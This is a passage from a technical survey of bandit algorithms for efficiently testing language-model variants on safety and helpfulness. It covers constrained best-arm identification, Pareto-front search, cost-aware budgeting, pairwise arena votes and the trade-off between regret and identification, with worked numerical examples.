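where λ_d is the importance of score d. With L = 1 and equal weights, C wins the running example with a loss of 0.12, just ahead of B with 0.14. That narrow lead is why this target needs 20,000 evaluations.

Their algorithm, AFM-Elim, works in rounds of increasing precision. In each round, it computes an optimistic and a pessimistic loss for every remaining set, and drops a set if its optimistic loss is worse than some other set's pessimistic loss. One test of an arm improves the estimates for every set that contains it. The exact version must list all possible sets, and 200 variants have 1.3 million possible sets of three. A faster version avoids listing them all but may return more than L arms.

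Xue and colleagues tested AFM-Elim on 12 classifiers trained on Adult, a standard set of census records. The 15 scores were accuracies for different demographic groups, and the aim was to find the best pair. AFM-Elim found the right pair in all 100 runs, using about a third as many evaluations as a method that first found the best classifier for each group.

That extra step can take very many evaluations. *Optimal Multi-Objective Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Chen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find the best arm for every score. In its example, one arm scores (100, 0, 50) and the other (0, 100, 50 + ε). Both are obviously on the front, but finding the better arm for the third score takes a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε².

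The few-for-many loss assumes that each score can have its own variant. This is reasonable if the scores belong to different groups of customers, but it makes little sense if they are safety and helpfulness. With L = 2, A and D together have zero loss, because A is the safest variant and D the most helpful. To benefit from this, the developer would have to send harmful requests to A and harmless ones to D, and a system that could reliably tell the two kinds of request apart would hardly need two variants.

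### The most helpful variant above a floor

With a safety floor τ, the target is the most helpful variant whose true safety is at least τ. A search can wrongly choose a variant that meets the floor but is less helpful than the target, or one that is more helpful but below the floor, which Faizal and Nair call a *deceiver*. It can also reject the target because the target seems to be below the floor.

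The *constrained gap* covers all three mistakes. If sᵢ is the true safety of variant i, uᵢ is its true helpfulness, and s* and u* are the scores of the right variant, then

Δᵢ = min{ max(τ − sᵢ, u* − uᵢ), s* − τ }.

The inner maximum is the shortfall in helpfulness for an acceptable variant and the distance below the safety floor for a deceiver. A variant that is both unsafe and less helpful is selected only if the evaluation overestimates both its safety and its helpfulness, so the maximum is the larger of the two gaps. The last term is the correct variant's margin above the floor.

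Faizal and Nair derived this gap, with each score scaled by its noise, from a lower bound for two variants. They then built it into an algorithm, Constrained Successive Rejects. It uses the testing schedule of Successive Rejects, and after each round it takes these steps:

1. Find the leader, the most helpful variant whose average safety meets the floor. If none does, the leader is the safest variant.
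2. Estimate every other variant's gap from the leader.
3. Remove the variant with the largest gap. In a tie, remove the least safe of those that appear to be below the floor. If none of them appears to be below it, remove the least helpful.

At the end, it returns the last variant and reports whether that variant appears to meet the floor. This matters in safety testing because there may be no acceptable variant.

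The probability of error is at most c(K) × exp(−βT / (L × H2)). L and H2 are defined as for Successive Rejects, except that H2 uses the constrained gaps. The theorem does not specify the constant β, so a developer cannot use the bound to set a budget. For more than two variants, Faizal and Nair only conjecture a matching lower bound.

Faizal and Nair compared their algorithm, Constrained Successive Rejects, with a simpler rule, Infeasible First, which removes the least safe variant if any appear to be below the floor, and otherwise removes the least helpful. Suppose the floor is 0.90 and B's only rivals are two very cautious variants, with safety 0.99 and helpfulness 0.40 and 0.30. If B's average safety after the first round is 0.89, Infeasible First removes it. Because B is only 0.01 below the floor, Constrained Successive Rejects removes the least helpful variant instead, so B gets more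 tests. In a simulation of this kind, Faizal and Nair found that the error fell faster under their rule. In three other simulations, the two rules did about equally well.

### GENSEC

Li and colleagues extended this search to prompts with shared features, in the same paper as GENPSI. Their algorithm, GENSEC, leaves open how to schedule the rounds, choose the tests and estimate the scores. After each round, it ranks the variants that appear to meet the floor by helpfulness, places the others below them in order of safety, and keeps the top of the list. Infeasible First uses the same ranking. Li and colleagues call the version without shared features CSR, after Faizal and Nair's algorithm, although it lacks that algorithm's more careful rule.

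They prove an error bound for a linear model with h features, using Sequential Halving and a G-optimal design. It assumes that at least one variant meets the floor and that T is at least 45h × ⌈log₂K⌉. The chance of missing the right variant is then at most

48⌈log₂K⌉ × exp(−⌊T/⌈log₂K⌉⌋ / (24σ² × h × H)),

where H is the largest value of 1/Δᵢ² among the other variants.

The proof first bounds the probability that any one variant ranks above the right one. The algorithm removes the right variant only if enough others rank above it to fill all the places in the next round. The expected number of variants ranked above it therefore limits the probability of removal in each round, and summing these limits over the rounds gives the overall bound. Li and colleagues emphasize that the bound's leading factor grows only like log K, compared with K³ in Faizal and Nair's bound. As with GEGE, though,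 this factor affects the required budget only logarithmically.

In the running example, B is the right answer whether the safety floor is 0.90 or 0.88, but its margin above the floor is 0.02 at 0.90 and 0.04 at 0.88.

| Variant | Inner maximum, floor 0.90 | Gap | Inner maximum, floor 0.88 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
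| E | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

H is therefore 2,500 with a floor of 0.90 and 625 with a floor of 0.88. If each variant has its own feature, GENSEC's bound falls to 5% at about 2.2 million evaluations with the higher floor and 540,000 with the lower one. EGE-SR's bound for the whole front reaches 5% at 876,000. As with the other bounds, these budgets are far too large, but their order agrees with the first table. A floor can make the search harder or easier than finding the whole front, depending on how close the best acceptable variant is to the floor.

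The other variants need less testing than their gaps suggest. Even F has a gap of 0.02 with the higher floor, though a few tests would show that it is unsafe. Only B needs precise measurement, and further tests of F don't help measure B's margin.

Li and colleagues also tested GENSEC on news-summary prompts, with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. This time they aimed to maximize ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, while meeting a minimum score for brevity. They mention safety thresholds as a use for the method but did not test one.

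With Gemma, 100 prompts and an average of three evaluations per prompt, CSR scored 0.134, a version with a small neural network scored 0.139, and uniform allocation scored 0.021. A prompt that was too long-winded counted as zero, so uniform allocation must usually have picked an unacceptable one. With ten evaluations per prompt, the scores rose to 0.143, 0.147 and 0.044. Adaptive testing clearly helped, but the neural network added little.

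However, the measure of success was lenient, because a prompt counted as acceptable if its brevity score was at least 90% of the required minimum. Under the same rule, a safety floor of 0.90 would become 0.81, and choosing C, which has twice B's rate of unsafe answers, would count as a success.

### The front above a floor

A developer can also combine the two aims and look for the front among the variants that meet the floor. The obvious method is to find all the acceptable variants first and then their front. Kone and colleagues, in their work on constraints, show that this can waste almost any number of evaluations, because it requires deciding whether every variant meets the floor, even one that is clearly worse than another acceptable variant.

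For example, if the floor is 0.81, proving that E is below it takes a very large number of tests, because E's true safety is 0.80. But B is acceptable and beats E by at least 0.06 on both scores. Showing this is much easier and is enough to reject E.

Kone and colleagues' algorithm, e-cAPE, needs only one valid reason to reject a variant. At every step, it picks a variant whose status is still uncertain and tests it together with the possibly acceptable variant that comes closest to dominating it. It stops when it has confidently classified every variant as on the front, below the floor, or dominated by an acceptable variant. The final report gives a reason for each rejection, which could help a developer who has to justify a release.

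Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of evaluations needed is a sum over the variants. A rejected variant contributes 1/(distance to the floor)² or 1/gap², depending on why it is rejected, and the algorithm's bound uses the valid set of reasons that gives the smallest sum. A variant on the front contributes the larger of these two terms. With a floor of 0.81, the sum is about 2,740. Finding the acceptable variants first takes about 12,750, of which E accounts for 10,000.

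In simulations based on an arthritis drug trial, Kone and colleagues looked for the best doses with at least 40% on both efficacy and non-toxicity. The 75 mg dose was close to a limit but also worse than the 150 mg dose. e-cAPE needed fewer evaluations than the two-stage method, which had to determine whether the 75 mg dose met the limit. It also did better on the Covid-19 vaccine data with a minimum antibody response. These results are for fixed confidence, so they do not bound the chance of error for a developer whose budget runs out before the method stops.

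### When to look for the front and when to set a floor

The best argument for finding the whole front is that it contains the best variant for every floor. If another variant were both safer and more helpful than that one, it would also meet the floor and be the better choice. A developer who knows the front can move from B to A if a regulator raises the floor from 0.90 to 0.95, or to C if a customer needs only 0.80. A developer who searched only for the best variant above 0.90 may have stopped testing C early and know little about it.

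A front also shows how much helpfulness is lost by raising the safety floor. Going from B to A halves the rate of unsafe answers but lowers helpfulness by 0.12, and a developer might want to know that before choosing a floor. Kone and colleagues make a similar argument about early vaccine research, where nobody yet knows which immune responses matter most.

A floor makes more sense when it is set externally and is unlikely to change. A developer who is not allowed to release anything below 0.90 gains nothing from proving that D is more helpful than C. Finding the front also doesn't settle whether B meets the floor. A tester can be sure that B is on the front, because it compares well with the other variants, and still be unsure whether its safety is 0.89 or 0.92.

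If the floor may change within limits, the developer can search for the front above the lowest floor that anyone is likely to accept. In the running example, a floor of 0.81 leaves A, B and C to choose from later and removes the need to compare C with D. This search can still take more evaluations than finding the full front, as the first table shows, because C is only 0.03 above that floor.

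## How should the budget be split when variants and scores differ in cost?

The theorems so far assume that every evaluation costs the same and returns all the scores at once. Safety testing often violates both assumptions. A variant that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens than one that answers directly, so each test of it costs more. Human graders cost more than automatic ones, and a developer may need them for only one of the two scores. Safety and helpfulness tests also use different requests, so a developer can run either kind without the other.

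### Variants that cost more to test

In their paper on costs, Xue and colleagues adapt EGE-SR to variants with different prices. Their algorithm, CoPSI, assumes that the tester knows the price of one evaluation of each variant. The prices are on a scale where none is above 1 or below some positive number λ. Each evaluation still returns every score. In each round, CoPSI takes these steps:

1. Add up the prices of the remaining variants to get C, the cost of testing each of them once.
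2. Test each remaining variant until it has had budget/(L × C) evaluations in total, rounded down.
3. Remove the variant with the largest estimated gap and classify it as EGE-SR would.

The number L keeps the total cost within the budget, whatever order the variants leave in:

L = 1 + 1/(1 + λ) + 1/(1 + 2λ) + … + 1/(1 + (K − 1)λ).

EGE-SR's schedule depends only on how many variants are left. CoPSI's later rounds become much longer if it removes an expensive variant early, but only slightly longer if it keeps that variant.

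Suppose that A in the running example reasons at length and costs 1 per evaluation, while the other five variants cost 0.25 each. A budget of 1,125 would cover 500 evaluations of each variant. L is 3.98, and if all averages equal the true means, CoPSI runs as follows.

| Round | Variants tested | Cost of testing each once | Evaluations each so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 2.25 | 125 | F is dominated |
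| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 2.00 | 141 | E is dominated |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 1.75 | 161 | D is on the front |
| 4 | A, B, C | 1.50 | 188 | C is on the front |
| 5 | A, B | 1.25 | 225 | both are on the front |

This run costs only 435, or 39% of the budget, and even A and B get fewer tests than under uniform allocation. L is so large because it covers the case where a variant of price 1 is removed in every round while all the others have the lowest price. That cannot happen when only one variant is expensive. The proof uses L only to keep the run within budget, so a developer who knows the prices can calculate L from the worst removal order for those prices instead. In this example, the worst order removes A first, which lowers L to 2.23 and allows 79% more evaluations in every round. The developer can spend whatever is left at the end on the last two variants.

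Xue and colleagues measure difficulty by

H_c = the largest value, over all sets of variants, of (total price of the set)/Δ₍ₖ₎²,

where k is the number of variants in the set and Δ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest gap. If every price is 1, this is the same as H2, which is 1,389 in the running example. With the prices above, the largest value comes from A and any one other variant, and H_c is 1.25/0.04², or about 781.

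They prove that, for budgets of at least 2 × L × H_c, CoPSI returns the wrong front with probability at most

2K²q × exp(−budget/(256 × L × H_c)),

where q is the number of scores. The proof requires every average to be within a sixteenth of the relevant gap, and the 256 is the square of that 16. In the example, the bound falls to 5% at a budget of about 6.3 million. If all six variants cost 1, it would do so at 6.9 million. Making five of the six variants four times cheaper therefore hardly improves the guarantee, because L rises from 2.45 to 3.98 as H_c falls. With the smaller L of 2.23, the figure is 3.5 million.

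H_c also does not depend on whether the expensive variant is the hard one to classify. It combines the k highest prices with the k smallest gaps, even if they belong to different variants, because the tester does not know in advance which variants will remain. H_c would still be 781 if F were the expensive variant instead of A, even though F is clearly off the front and needs few tests. Dividing each variant's price by its squared gap and adding the results gives 994 when A is expensive and 538 when F is.

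CoPSI tests all the remaining variants equally often, even when one is much cheaper to test than another. To measure the difference between two variants as precisely as possible on a given budget, a tester should make the number of tests for each variant inversely proportional to the square root of its price per test. If variant B costs a quarter as much as variant A, it should get twice as many tests, which saves only 10% compared with testing both equally often. If B costs a hundredth as much, it should get ten times as many tests, which saves 40%.

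### Tests on mathematics and common-sense questions

Xue and colleagues tried CoPSI on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and PIQA, which contains questions about everyday physics. Each variant combined a model, a temperature, a limit on answer length and a prompt style. There were 108 variants for GSM8K and 132 for PIQA, and the two scores were accuracy and speed. Xue and colleagues recorded every variant's results on 1,000 questions. They used 200 of these to estimate how much of the budget one test of the variant would use, measured in average tokens, and drew simulated tests at random from the other 800.

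Many of the variants had equal or almost equal scores, so Xue and colleagues kept only 14 for the main experiment. These were seven models, including GPT-2, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, at two temperatures each, chosen without looking at the results. Two of the 14 were on the front for GSM8K, where the smallest gap was 0.005, and three were on the front for PIQA, where the smallest gap was 0.010.

The table shows how often each method returned the wrong front in 500 simulated runs with the largest budget, which allowed about 5,000 tests per variant.

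| Method | GSM8K | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| CoPSI | 0.4% | 14.8% |
| Elimination that ignores prices | 0.6% | 16.4% |
| Uniform allocation | 2.6% | 27.0% |

Elimination clearly helped at this budget, although uniform allocation was competitive at the smallest budgets. With about 20 tests per variant on GSM8K, CoPSI was wrong 61% of the time and uniform allocation 66%.

The benefit of knowing the costs is much less certain. On GSM8K, CoPSI gave two wrong answers and the method that ignores costs gave three. On PIQA, the counts were 74 and 82. Both differences could be chance. Xue and colleagues attribute the small difference to the variants' similar costs. Even among all 132 PIQA variants, the average number of tokens ranged only from 95 to 152. CoPSI might help more when comparing a direct variant with one that uses ten times as many tokens, but the experiments did not include such a comparison.

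Xue and colleagues also tried the full sets of variants, using F1 to give partial credit for nearly correct answers. F1 is twice the number of variants in both the true front and the returned set, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. With about 10 tests per variant, CoPSI scored 0.323 on GSM8K and 0.250 on PIQA, while uniform allocation scored 0.265 and 0.148. With about 200, CoPSI scored 0.727 and 0.486, uniform allocation scored 0.677 and 0.409, and the method that ignores prices scored 0.732 and 0.480, slightly better than CoPSI on GSM8K and slightly worse on PIQA.

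The number of tokens varies from one answer to the next. When Xue and colleagues charged for the tokens actually used but had CoPSI plan with average token counts, its error rates did not change, because the variation averages out over thousands of tests. CoPSI also leaves some money unspent, about 15% with 14 variants of equal price, which helps cover overruns. A developer with a small budget and a few very long answers would have less protection against overruns.

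### Buying one score at a time

CoPSI measures every score in each evaluation. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares such joint evaluations with tests that return only one score each. The comparison is for fixed confidence and assumes normally distributed noise that is independent across scores and equally large on each. If there are M scores and the allowed risk of error is very small, the best method with single-score tests needs between 1 and M times as many tests as the best method with joint evaluations.

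The ratio depends on what the tester wants to find out. If one of two variants leads by the same amount on every score, proving that it dominates takes M times as many single-score tests, because the tester has to confirm each lead separately. If the scores have a strict order of priority and the variants differ on the first, only that score matters, so the tester can put every test into it and the ratio is 1. In simulations with up to 12 scores, the ratio grew roughly in line with M in the first case and stayed near 1 in the second.

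With two scores, a developer therefore needs at most twice as many separate tests as joint evaluations, and each test may cost only half as much. If the joint price is the sum of the two single prices, testing separately never has to cost more, because the developer can always buy both tests, and it often costs less. For example, B's lead over E is twice as large on safety as on helpfulness, so the safety lead takes only a quarter as many tests to confirm. By the same theory, this pair needs 1.25 times as many separate tests as joint evaluations, so at half the price per test, separate testing is about 37% cheaper.

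Joint evaluations are more efficient when one response can provide many scores. Once a model has written a long answer, grading it for several kinds of harm may use little more of the budget. Suppose two variants each lead on half of M scores, always by the same margin. One could dominate the other only if all M/2 of the other's leads disappeared, so the evidence against dominance adds up across those scores. Showing that neither dominates takes half as many joint evaluations with eight scores as with four. But in public ratings of four language models on five scores, such evenly balanced leads were rare.

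### Comparing two models on one score

In an arena, people send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, show how to find a Pareto front from such votes. Each test compares two models on one score, costs one unit and returns a win for one of them. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j on score d is

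1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢᵈ − θⱼᵈ))).

The tester never observes the strengths θ directly. Shan and colleagues use *Borda scores* so that the tester doesn't have to estimate them. A model's Borda score is its average chance of beating the other models, and the tester can estimate it by comparing the model with random opponents. For three models with strengths 2, 1 and 0, the Borda scores are 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19. A stronger model has a better chance than a weaker one against any given opponent, so Borda scores rank the models in the same order as their strengths. This holds for every measure, such as safety or helpfulness, so Borda scores and strengths give the same Pareto front.

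Their algorithm, VB-EGE, applies empirical gap elimination to the Borda scores. It works with fixed confidence, in phases numbered m = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Compare each remaining model with random opponents until it has had 2 × 4ᵐ × log(4Kqm²/δ) comparisons on every score, rounded up.
2. Estimate the Borda scores and compute the gaps as in EGE.
3. If the largest gap is above about 2^(1−m), remove that model, classify it and recompute the other gaps. Repeat until no gap is large enough, then start the next phase.

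The algorithm stops when one model is left, and that model joins the front. It always draws random opponents from the original list, including models it has already removed, because the Borda scores would otherwise change after each removal.

With probability at least 1 − δ, VB-EGE returns the exact front after at most

Kq + 128q × the sum over all models of log(4KqMᵢ²/δ)/Δᵢ²

comparisons, where Δᵢ is model i's gap in Borda scores and Mᵢ = 1 + ⌈log₂(4/Δᵢ)⌉.

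Shan and colleagues derive the lower bound from a case where one model leads all the others by Δ in strength on every score. Raising any other model by 2Δ on a single score would put it on the front. A tester has to rule out all q(K − 1) of these possibilities, which takes at least about 2.4 × q(K − 1)/Δ² comparisons for δ = 5%. If the range of strengths is fixed, this matches the upper bound apart from constants and logarithms, but the constants are large. For six models and two scores, with gaps in strength of at least 1 and no two strengths more than 2 apart, the lower bound is 24 comparisons and the upper bound is about 1.5 million.

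Shan and colleagues tested VB-EGE on recorded votes from three public arenas. The scores covered different kinds of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing in the first arena. They kept only votes with a clear winner and sampled from them at random, with replacement. The last two columns give the number of comparisons that two other methods needed, as a multiple of VB-EGE's. One is VB-EGE without elimination. The other tests all pairs equally and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results.

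| Arena | Scores | Models | Recorded votes | Comparisons by VB-EGE | Without elimination | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 35 | 73,135 | 86.8 million | 16.5× | 18.3× |
| Search | 9 | 8 | 4,305 | 124.3 million | 4.0× | 1.2× |
| Images | 8 | 12 | 23,458 | 8.8 million | 4.6× | 1.7× |

The images arena has fewer distinct votes than the table shows, because one vote can count for several kinds of prompt.

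All three methods found the front of the recorded data in all 100 runs on each arena. Elimination saved a lot, especially with 35 models. But VB-EGE still drew each recorded vote hundreds or thousands of times on average, and a developer with real human graders could not collect nearly that many new votes. The stopping rule seems very cautious, since it allowed an error rate of 5% and made no errors.

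Ties are a further difficulty, since between 28% and 38% of the votes among these models had no clear winner. When Shan and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both models, the front in the general arena gained a fourth model. The front in the images arena stayed the same, but finding it took 13 times as many comparisons.

Ties would be far more common for safety. Suppose graders compare the safety of one response from A and one from B to the same harmful request. If the two variants fail independently, both responses will be safe or both unsafe 89% of the time. Leaving out the ties discards most of the votes, while counting each as half a win gives A a win rate of only 52%. Pairwise voting is therefore better suited to helpfulness, where graders can usually prefer one of two acceptable answers, than to the safety of variants that rarely fail.

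### When safety tests are worth more

VB-EGE tests a remaining model equally often on every score, which is wasteful if one score is much harder to settle than the other. For pass-or-fail marks, making a difference between two variants as large as two standard errors takes about

4 × (pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))/(pᵢ − pⱼ)²

tests of each, where pᵢ and pⱼ are their true rates on that score. Showing that A is safer than B takes 280 safety tests of each. Showing that B is more helpful than E takes 473 helpfulness tests of each, but only 65 safety tests of each are needed to show that B is also safer.

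The next table applies this rule to every comparison needed to establish the front. It assumes the developer already knows which comparisons matter, so a real search would take more tests.

| Variant | Safety tests | Helpfulness tests | Joint evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 123 | 280 |
| B | 280 | 473 | 473 |
| C | 130 | 312 | 312 |
| D | 70 | 312 | 312 |
| E | 65 | 473 | 473 |
| F | 26 | 18 | 26 |
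| Total | 851 | 1,711 | 1,876 |

Each joint evaluation includes one safety test and one helpfulness test, so 1,876 joint evaluations contain 3,752 tests. Running the two kinds of test separately takes 2,562 tests, about a third fewer. The developer should run twice as many helpfulness tests as safety tests, even if safety matters more. Most of these variants are safe most of the time, so their safety scores vary less than their helpfulness scores, and two of the closest comparisons (B with E, and C with D) depend on helpfulness.

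A safety floor shifts the split to about four safety tests for every helpfulness test. Suppose the developer wants the most helpful variant with safety of at least 0.90. The hardest task is to show that B, at 0.92, is above the floor, which takes 736 safety tests of B. Another 245 are enough to show that C, D, E and F are below it. The only helpfulness tests needed are 123 each of A and B, to show that B is more helpful. The total is about 980 safety tests and 250 helpfulness tests.

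Measuring safety also takes more tests when all the variants are very safe and the developer cares about the ratio between their failure rates. It takes about 12/f tests per variant to distinguish one that fails on a small share f of harmful requests from one that fails twice as often. Claude Fable 5.1 with its system prompt has a failure rate of 0.47%, which would require about 2,500 tests per variant.

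The relative cost of the two scores matters less to the budget split than one might expect when a decision depends on both. To show that B dominates E, the developer has to confirm that B leads on each score. Running fewer tests of the more expensive score would leave a large risk of error on that score, which extra tests of the cheaper one could not reduce.

Prices matter more when the developer can reach the same decision in two ways. The developer can also reject E by comparing it with C, which is far more helpful than E but only 0.04 safer. This comparison takes many safety tests and few helpfulness tests. It is cheaper if a helpfulness test costs more than about twice as much as a safety test, after accounting for the tests of B and C that the developer needs anyway. That could easily happen if people grade helpfulness and a program grades safety.

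### Choosing the variant and the score together

In practice, the developer has to find out during testing which comparisons are close. Buckingham, Rojas Gonzalez and Branke (2023), in *Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations*, propose a rule that chooses which variant to test at each step, and on which score. They explain that one score may be worth testing more often than another because it is cheaper or because it is harder to learn.

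Their rule, C-MOKG, uses a separate Gaussian process to predict each score. For a given weighting w of the scores, the developer would currently choose the variant with the highest predicted weighted sum. A new test may change the predictions and lead to a better choice. The value of testing variant x on score d is the expected improvement per unit of cost:

(1/c_d) × the average over w of { E[highest predicted sum after the test] − highest predicted sum now },

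where c_d is the price of one test of score d. The rule picks the variant and the score with the highest value.

A test has little value if it is unlikely to change which variant is chosen. Suppose that, for one weighting, the best variant has a predicted sum of 0.80 and a rival has 0.78. A batch of helpfulness tests on the rival would typically move its predicted sum by 0.03, and a batch of safety tests by 0.01. If these changes are normally distributed, the helpfulness batch would raise the chosen variant's predicted sum by 0.0045 on average, and the safety batch by 0.00008. The helpfulness batch is therefore the better use of the budget unless it costs more than about 50 times as much.

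Buckingham and colleagues tried C-MOKG on two families of 100 artificial problems, each with two settings and two scores. Each test of the first score cost 1, and each test of the second cost 10. The first score was harder to learn because it changed more abruptly with the settings in one family and had much more noise in the other. For the same total cost, C-MOKG and two existing methods did better when they could test the scores separately.

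These problems favored separate testing because the score that was cheaper to measure was also harder to learn. A developer would be in a similar position if an automatic grader measured safety, and safety varied erratically between settings while human-graded helpfulness changed smoothly. If the expensive score were the harder one to learn, cost and difficulty would favor measuring different scores, and the savings could be much smaller.

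Buckingham and colleagues also compared averaging the rule over all weightings with picking one weighting at random at each step. When the scores were tested separately, averaging was much better. They suggest that some random weightings overemphasized the expensive score, so the search used budget on a part of the front that was already well known.

Buckingham and colleagues prove that the rule eventually finds the best variant for every weighting if the Gaussian processes describe the scores correctly. The proof does not show how likely the answer is to be wrong when the budget runs out, and it does not cover front variants that no weighting would choose, like G in the earlier example. In the experiments, the rule still did well when measured by hypervolume, which also counts such variants. They think this is because the tests it chooses improve the predictions for the whole front.

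## Does regret during exploration matter when the pulls are tests?

Poor responses during in-house tests harm no user, so testing only uses up the evaluation budget. EGE, GEGE and CoPSI are therefore designed only to return a correct final answer.

In a live trial, the losses along the way matter too. Companies often run such trials as A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. With a single score, the *regret*, or total loss, after T tests is

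R(T) = T × (the best variant's true mean) − (the sum of the true means of the variants tested).

If helpfulness is the only score and 3,000 users each send one harmless request, answered by one of the running example's six variants, uniform allocation has a regret of 510. This means users together get 510 fewer good answers, on average, than if D had answered everyone. Successive Rejects lowers the regret to about 367 by dropping poor variants early. But its rounds get longer as the budget grows, so doubling the number of users roughly doubles the regret.

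Methods designed for low regret do much better in a long trial. The best known is UCB (upper confidence bound). It gives each variant an optimistic estimate, equal to its average plus a margin that shrinks as results come in, and always uses the variant with the highest estimate. Its regret grows only logarithmically with T.

### Why low regret slows down identification

A trial of two equally noisy variants measures the difference between them most precisely if half the users get each. If only 10% get the worse variant, the trial needs 2.8 times as many users for the same precision, but 44% fewer people get the worse variant. More extreme splits can bring this reduction close to 50%, but they make the trial much longer.

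Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, let the tester choose a compromise. Their method, UCB_α, uses the margin

ε_n = √( (2σ²/n) × log(3(log n)²/δ) )

for a variant with n results, where δ is the accepted risk of error. The next user gets the variant with the higher value of average + α × ε_n. The trial ends when the two ranges of average ± ε_n no longer overlap.

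With α = 1, the better variant may get almost all the users, and the worse one may never get enough for the trial to end. With α above 1, the better variant gets at most about ((α + 1)/(α − 1))² times as many users as the worse one while the trial continues. This limit is about 25 times for α = 1.5, and the split becomes nearly equal as α grows.

The table gives the main terms of the upper bounds for a small δ, where Δ is the difference between the two true means.

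| Method | Regret, as a multiple of (σ²/Δ) × log(1/δ) | Users needed, as a multiple of (σ²/Δ²) × log(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 8 | no guarantee |
| UCB_α with α = 1.5 | 12.5 | 325 |
| Equal split until the difference is clear | 16 | 32 |

Upper bounds alone do not prove that the methods rank in this order, but in simulations with two variants, Degenne and colleagues found that UCB_α with a small α had less regret than an equal split and took longer to decide. They also extend the method to repeat users of a product, whose results are not independent, by assigning each person to one variant for the whole trial.

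Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, study the same conflict with a fixed number of tests. Their example is a drug company that can run 1,000 tests on ten possible vaccines. It needs to find the best one but also protect the participants from side effects.

They prove that no algorithm can be the best at both. Take all problems with K variants, scores between 0 and 1 and a smallest gap of at least Δ. If an algorithm's chance of naming the wrong variant is at most exp(−φ)/4 on every such problem, then its regret on at least one of them is no less than

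φ × (K − 1)/(8Δ).

With six variants and a smallest gap of 0.06, reducing the risk of error to 5% means losing at least 17 good answers, and each further tenfold reduction means losing at least 24 more. These losses are small, but they grow with the length of the trial, T. The error of Successive Rejects falls exponentially with T, so its regret must grow in proportion to T. If an algorithm's regret grows only like log T, its error can fall no faster than a power of T.

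Zhong and colleagues also propose a version of UCB with an adjustable margin. Widening the margin lowers the risk of error but increases regret. In simulations based on ratings of 22 films and on 109 potential cancer drugs, this version found the best option with less regret and fewer tests than UCB_α. They caution that the comparison cannot be completely fair, because UCB_α has its own stopping rule. The theoretically best margin for identification also depends on the gaps, which the tester does not know.

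### Zero regret for an unsafe variant

With several scores, the usual measure is *Pareto regret*. Each test of a dominated variant adds that variant's gap to the regret (0.06 for E and 0.24 for F), and a test of a front variant adds nothing.

This makes the conflict between regret and identification less severe. Some of the hardest comparisons, A with B and C with D, add no regret however long the trial runs them. But the measure treats every front variant as equally good for users. The table applies this measure to the idealized run of EGE-SR with T = 3,000, assuming each test sends one harmful and one harmless request.

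| Variant | Tests | Pareto regret | Expected unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 768 | 0 | 31 |
| B | 768 | 0 | 61 |
| C | 512 | 0 | 82 |
| D | 384 | 0 | 115 |
| E | 308 | 18.5 | 62 |
| F | 256 | 61.4 | 102 |
| Total | 2,996 | 79.9 | 453 |

D gives more unsafe answers than any other variant, but testing it adds nothing to the regret because no other variant is more helpful. Replacing every test of D with a test of E would increase the regret but reduce the number of unsafe answers.

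A trial can have low Pareto regret even if it ignores safety. A variant's Pareto regret is at most the gap in helpfulness between it and the most helpful variant, because another variant must beat it on every score to dominate it. An ordinary UCB algorithm that maximizes helpfulness therefore keeps Pareto regret low by sending most users to D.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) gives an example with three arms that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three have zero Pareto regret, but only the last is acceptable if both scores must be at least 0.3. Pareto regret suits a trial where users would accept any variant on the front, such as one that compares speed with writing style, but it is a poor measure when one of the scores is safety.

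### PFIwR: finding the front with low Pareto regret

*Learning the Pareto Front Using Bootstrapped Observation Samples* (Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2023) presents PFIwR, an algorithm designed to find the whole front while keeping Pareto regret low. It uses the linear model and works with fixed confidence and a tolerance ε, like the approximate version of GEGE.

In a linear problem, avoiding regret can leave some weights unknown. In the earlier example with 200 variants, nearly all the front variants use the most safety data. A trial that tested only variants with that amount could not measure the effect of safety data, so it would have no basis for predicting the scores of variants with less.

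PFIwR deals with this by mixing a few exploration tests into the trial and using their results again and again. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a variant for possible exploration. The algorithm reduces the features of all K variants to h basic directions, picks one at random, and draws a variant that contributes to it.
2. If that variant has had too few exploration tests so far, test it and go to step 4.
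3. Otherwise, test a random variant from among the undecided ones that appear undominated. Combine the result with an old exploration result for the variant drawn in step 1, choosing the one that the algorithm has reused least.
4. Update the estimated weights, then accept or reject every variant whose status is clear.

By round t, the number of exploration rounds is of order h³ × log t, so they become rare in a long trial.

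To combine two results in step 3, the algorithm multiplies each by its own random number, with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds them. It combines their features using the same two numbers. The sum still follows the linear formula, so the algorithm can treat it as a test of an artificial variant. Every round therefore contributes to the estimates in a direction that the new test alone might have missed.

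An old result has the same random error each time the algorithm uses it, which makes the combined data less reliable than new tests. Kim and colleagues therefore add a *doubly robust estimator*, a technique for missing data. It first fills in missing scores with predictions from the combined data. It then treats each score as if there were only a known probability π of observing it, and replaces an observed score with

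prediction + (observed score − prediction)/π.

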